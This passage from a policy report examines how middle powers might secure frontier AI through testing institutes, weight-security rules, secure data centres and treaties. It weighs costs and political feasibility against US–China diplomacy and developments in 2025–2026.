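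Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise data centres, because the industry is already lucrative. They suggest faster approval for projects that meet public goals, such as using clean energy. A host country could add security to those goals. By Carnegie's figures, opening a 100-megawatt site six months sooner is worth about $353 million to its owner. That gain alone could cover an SL4 security team for 12 years, which at the assumed $25 million a year would cost $300 million before discounting.

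At $50 billion a gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion to build, and security hardening that doubled the non-equipment costs would add $1 billion. A developer might build elsewhere rather than pay that, so the host country would have to accept weaker protection, contribute to the cost, or give up the project.

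## Which measures and agreements are politically feasible

A government that can afford a secure data centre may still fail to get one, because it also needs a site that local people will accept, American chips, and future governments that will keep funding it. A treaty might cost a small country much less, but it would achieve little unless the United States and China joined.

### Five options compared

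The entries in this table are judgements, and some depend on details such as the size of a data centre.

| Option | Whose consent it needs | Worth having if others do nothing? | How to check compliance | How easily a later government can undo it | Who might retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | The national government; developers, for closed models before release | Yes | Published methods and results | Easily, by cutting its budget or changing its task | Probably nobody, unless it can block products |
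| Weight-security rules | The legislature; in practice also developers, who can stay away | Yes, if the country has weights worth guarding | Information requests, audits, attack exercises | Fairly easily, by postponing or not enforcing them | The United States, if the rules burden its companies |
| High-security data centre | The national government, local planners, and the United States for most chips | Yes, for secret work | Inspections by the owner and by suppliers | With difficulty once it is built | Probably nobody if it is small; rival states if it could train a frontier model |
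| Middle-power agreement | Every member | Partly | Members' reports, shared sites, inspections | Any member can leave | The United States, if the agreement targets its companies; possibly China |
| Treaty that includes the United States and China | Both of them, and most countries with large data centres | No | Chip counts, inspections, intelligence | A superpower can leave if it accepts the penalties | Members, against states that refuse to join or break the rules |

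A testing institute needs the fewest permissions, but a new government can easily redirect it. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias, which it had promised in 2023 to study. Months later the United States renamed its institute and also tasked it with resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, though both institutes still test models.

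A data centre is harder to abandon because the owner has spent most of the money before it opens. Even so, a later government could let it decline by not buying new chips.

A middle-power agreement is worth having even without the superpowers if its members buy equipment or do research together. If it only bans superintelligence research among its members, it restrains countries that are far from building superintelligence. A treaty that included both superpowers would restrain the countries closest to building it, but one of the main penalties in MIRI's and Belfield's designs is losing access to advanced chips. That threat would deter China less once it could make enough of its own.

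### The Centre for Future Generations' ratings

Evaluators at CFG scored a policy high on *political tractability* if institutions, politicians and affected groups already favoured it, and low if the evaluators expected serious opposition.

| Proposal | Political tractability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | High | Low |
| Promoting the EU's Code of Practice abroad | High | Low |
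| AI-powered cyber defence | High | Moderate |
| Scientific projects with other countries | High | Moderate |
| Zones with faster permits for data centres | Middling | Moderate |
| Hiring AI experts into government | Middling | High |
| High-security data centres | Middling | High |
| Verification technology | Middling | High |
| A joint research centre modelled on CERN | Middling | High |
| Partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan | Not rated | Not rated |

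Only three of CFG's twenty proposals have low tractability: a unified capital market, tax reform, and less dependence on others for energy, materials and security. Cyber defence probably scores well because it protects services that voters already care about and no foreign government has to approve it.

Verification technology has the same ratings as a high-security data centre, although CFG says its success depends on both the United States and China accepting it. The middling score is plausible for developing the technology in Europe, since that mainly takes money and engineers, but persuading the two rivals to use it would be much harder.

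The high score for the Code of Practice also looks optimistic in one respect. Most leading American companies have signed the code, but CFG wants other governments, including the American one, to treat companies that comply with it as meeting their own rules. Japan or South Korea might agree, but the Trump administration almost certainly would not.

CFG does not give partnerships between middle powers a rating, but it notes that the possible partners have different priorities and unequal ties to the two superpowers. It suggests that they start with joint statements and then fund research together. It also suggests pooling their bargaining power over chips. Joint statements would be easy to agree on, while using chip supplies as leverage is the step most likely to annoy the US government.

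### The retreat of 2025

Governments had become less willing to regulate AI before most of these proposals appeared. In 2023 the G7 asked developers, in a voluntary code, to test for biological threats and invest in cyber security. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". In the first half of that year, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in introducing the AI Act, and Britain kept delaying its AI bill.

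Kraus considers the Trump administration a major cause but not the only one. In late 2023, France had already joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models, though it had proposed such rules about 18 months earlier. In the meantime, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, was warning that the Act could kill the company. A government that pays for a national model may also become less keen on strict rules for developers, even without pressure from Washington.

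An EU law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

### Letters, pledges and talks in 2026

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI research, not for a halt. IFP found some evidence for their claim that companies are close to automating this research, but considered the dangers harder to measure. It also called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies.

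IFP's own version would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have a reason to move staff and chips to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, have all suggested they would support managing the pace of development. That idea is loose, so their statements are weak evidence that their companies would accept a particular limit.

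On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no other government is a party to it.

A few days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese and American texts side by side. The Chinese text still uses "AI", but otherwise the two texts contain nearly the same promises.

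The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The international network of testing institutes already does something similar without China.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, and the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports.

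Bessent then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower promise. He described no way to verify it. Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had already reached a similar understanding with Xi about nuclear decisions.

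The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has about two years left in office, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US-China trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

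The United States has been more willing to cooperate on protecting technology than on limiting it. On 15 November it and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. For a middle power that wants help with security, an agreement like this looks more promising than a treaty on superintelligence.

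Signing did not protect partners from American controls. One day after the signing, the US government announced its new chip licensing rule, which covers Singapore, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures against the new restrictions.

### Leicht's case against pressure from abroad

Leicht thinks campaigners in middle powers waste their influence when they try to restrain American developers. His examples include the AI Act, a call at the United Nations for "red lines" that AI must not cross, and the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for an agreement led by middle powers.

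A law that sets conditions for entering a large market can change how a company develops its models, since making a separate version for that market is rarely practical. Leicht argues that such laws work best while few politicians are paying attention, because officials can settle the details quietly and companies adapt before much opposition forms, as happened with the EU's data protection law. AI now draws too much political attention for this, and a developer that objects to a rule can ask the US government to intervene.

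Leicht thinks another weakness of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is that each member would have a strong incentive to defect. A government that made its own deal with Washington could escape American retaliation and leave the others to face it.

Leicht also thinks these campaigns do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European or internationalist. Campaigners make treaties harder to get by announcing that they want to use them to constrain the United States. At home, they ask their governments to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world, and many campaigners have been reluctant to support European data centres for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race. Officials then take them less seriously on subjects where they could help, such as defence against criminals who use AI.

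Events in 2025 and 2026 support Leicht's claim about American resistance. His claim about lost credibility is harder to check because it rests mainly on his own observation of policy debates. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective way to apply the Act, but predicts that substantial enforcement will be unrealistic if it becomes a real burden for developers. A heavy fine would test this prediction. The information requests that the Commission sent in August 2026 do not, because answering them is a small burden for a large company.

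McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, object to treaties from an American point of view. They argue that a treaty would end up restraining only the United States, because authoritarian states would cheat and inspectors would need access to models and code that neither governments nor companies would give them.

Some of their evidence is now out of date. They noted in January 2025 that companies had refused to give testing institutes early access to models, but OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, now give AISI access voluntarily. Some proposed checks, such as counting chips, don't require access to code. But much of the verification equipment is still unproven, so McBride and Thierer's worry about cheating remains reasonable.

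### Whether an incident would change minds

Treaty advocates reply that a proposal can be politically impossible one year and popular the next. According to Leicht, defenders of the red lines expect leaders to turn to an existing text once AI becomes a pressing political issue. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, an incident leads governments to negotiate. The outcome can be stable international rules, or a pause that fails because developers continue their work in secret.

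The events of 2026 give this reply some support. Within three months of the July break-in at Hugging Face, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel and six American companies had signed the White House accord. Australia ordered its review in September, after learning of the Medicare intrusion. But neither the channel nor the accord limits how developers train models, and Trump was still rejecting international regulation in November. The incidents may not have caused the US–China agreement, because the two leaders had been meeting since May and were also discussing trade.

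None of these incidents is known to have done great damage. An incident that shut down a country's hospitals might persuade more governments to accept limits, but those limits could be badly chosen. IFP worries that public anger could lead to crude measures such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would block the secure data centres that a country needs for its own defence.

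Leicht and the treaty advocates disagree mainly about what Washington would do after a shock. He expects it to keep rejecting limits set abroad. Washington might still come to want limits for its own reasons, and it would then need a way to check that China was complying.

Middle powers can prepare for that without threatening anyone by testing verification equipment and drafting possible terms. They would have some support in Washington, because IFP wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. This work seems much less likely to provoke the United States than a plan for sanctions, and the equipment would still be useful for smaller agreements.

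### Why national measures can also fail

A country that gives up on treaties and concentrates on its own security can still face American pressure. In February 2025 Trump signed an order on using tariffs and other measures against foreign policies that harm or discriminate against American companies, such as taxes on digital services. Kraus reports that the Trump administration has also lobbied against efforts to implement the AI Act. Leicht doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation either.

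Rules on securing model weights are probably easier to defend than digital taxes, because the United States also wants to protect its companies' models from Chinese spies. A government can strengthen its case by applying the same rules to domestic and foreign companies and by not asking for trade secrets it doesn't need.

Foreign developers can also resist by staying out of the market. According to McBride and Thierer, many AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers because of the EU's rules. If that can happen to a market of about 440 million people, a small country has little hope of imposing unusual demands. It could instead copy the EU's security duties word for word, so companies that already comply would have almost nothing extra to do.

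Data centres face opposition from local residents, who may object to the noise or fear higher electricity bills. Secrecy about a site gives them less information to judge it by. CFG notes that approvals in the EU can take more than 48 months and that developers struggle to get land and power, though protests are only one possible reason for the delays. It suggests using old coal plants, which already have industrial zoning and often a grid connection of 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Greece is converting former lignite mines this way.

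A five-megawatt site for secret work is likely to face much less opposition than a commercial campus that draws as much electricity as a city. It needs only a tiny fraction of the power, and a government could put it on an existing military base, where the state already owns the land and the neighbours are used to fences and guards.

Testing institutes rarely provoke objections from neighbouring countries, but they need exceptions to civil service rules on pay and hiring. CFG wants governments to pay AI experts nearly as much as companies do and to hire them without the usual months-long process, which may annoy existing staff and finance ministries. Britain recruited people from OpenAI and DeepMind within months, while bureaucracy and salary limits meant the EU's AI Office hired mostly more junior staff.

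Recruits from industry usually lack security clearances, which take 6 to 18 months to get. A new institute could start them on open models and public benchmarks while they wait. It would also need conflict-of-interest rules, since some recruits will have come from the companies whose models they test.
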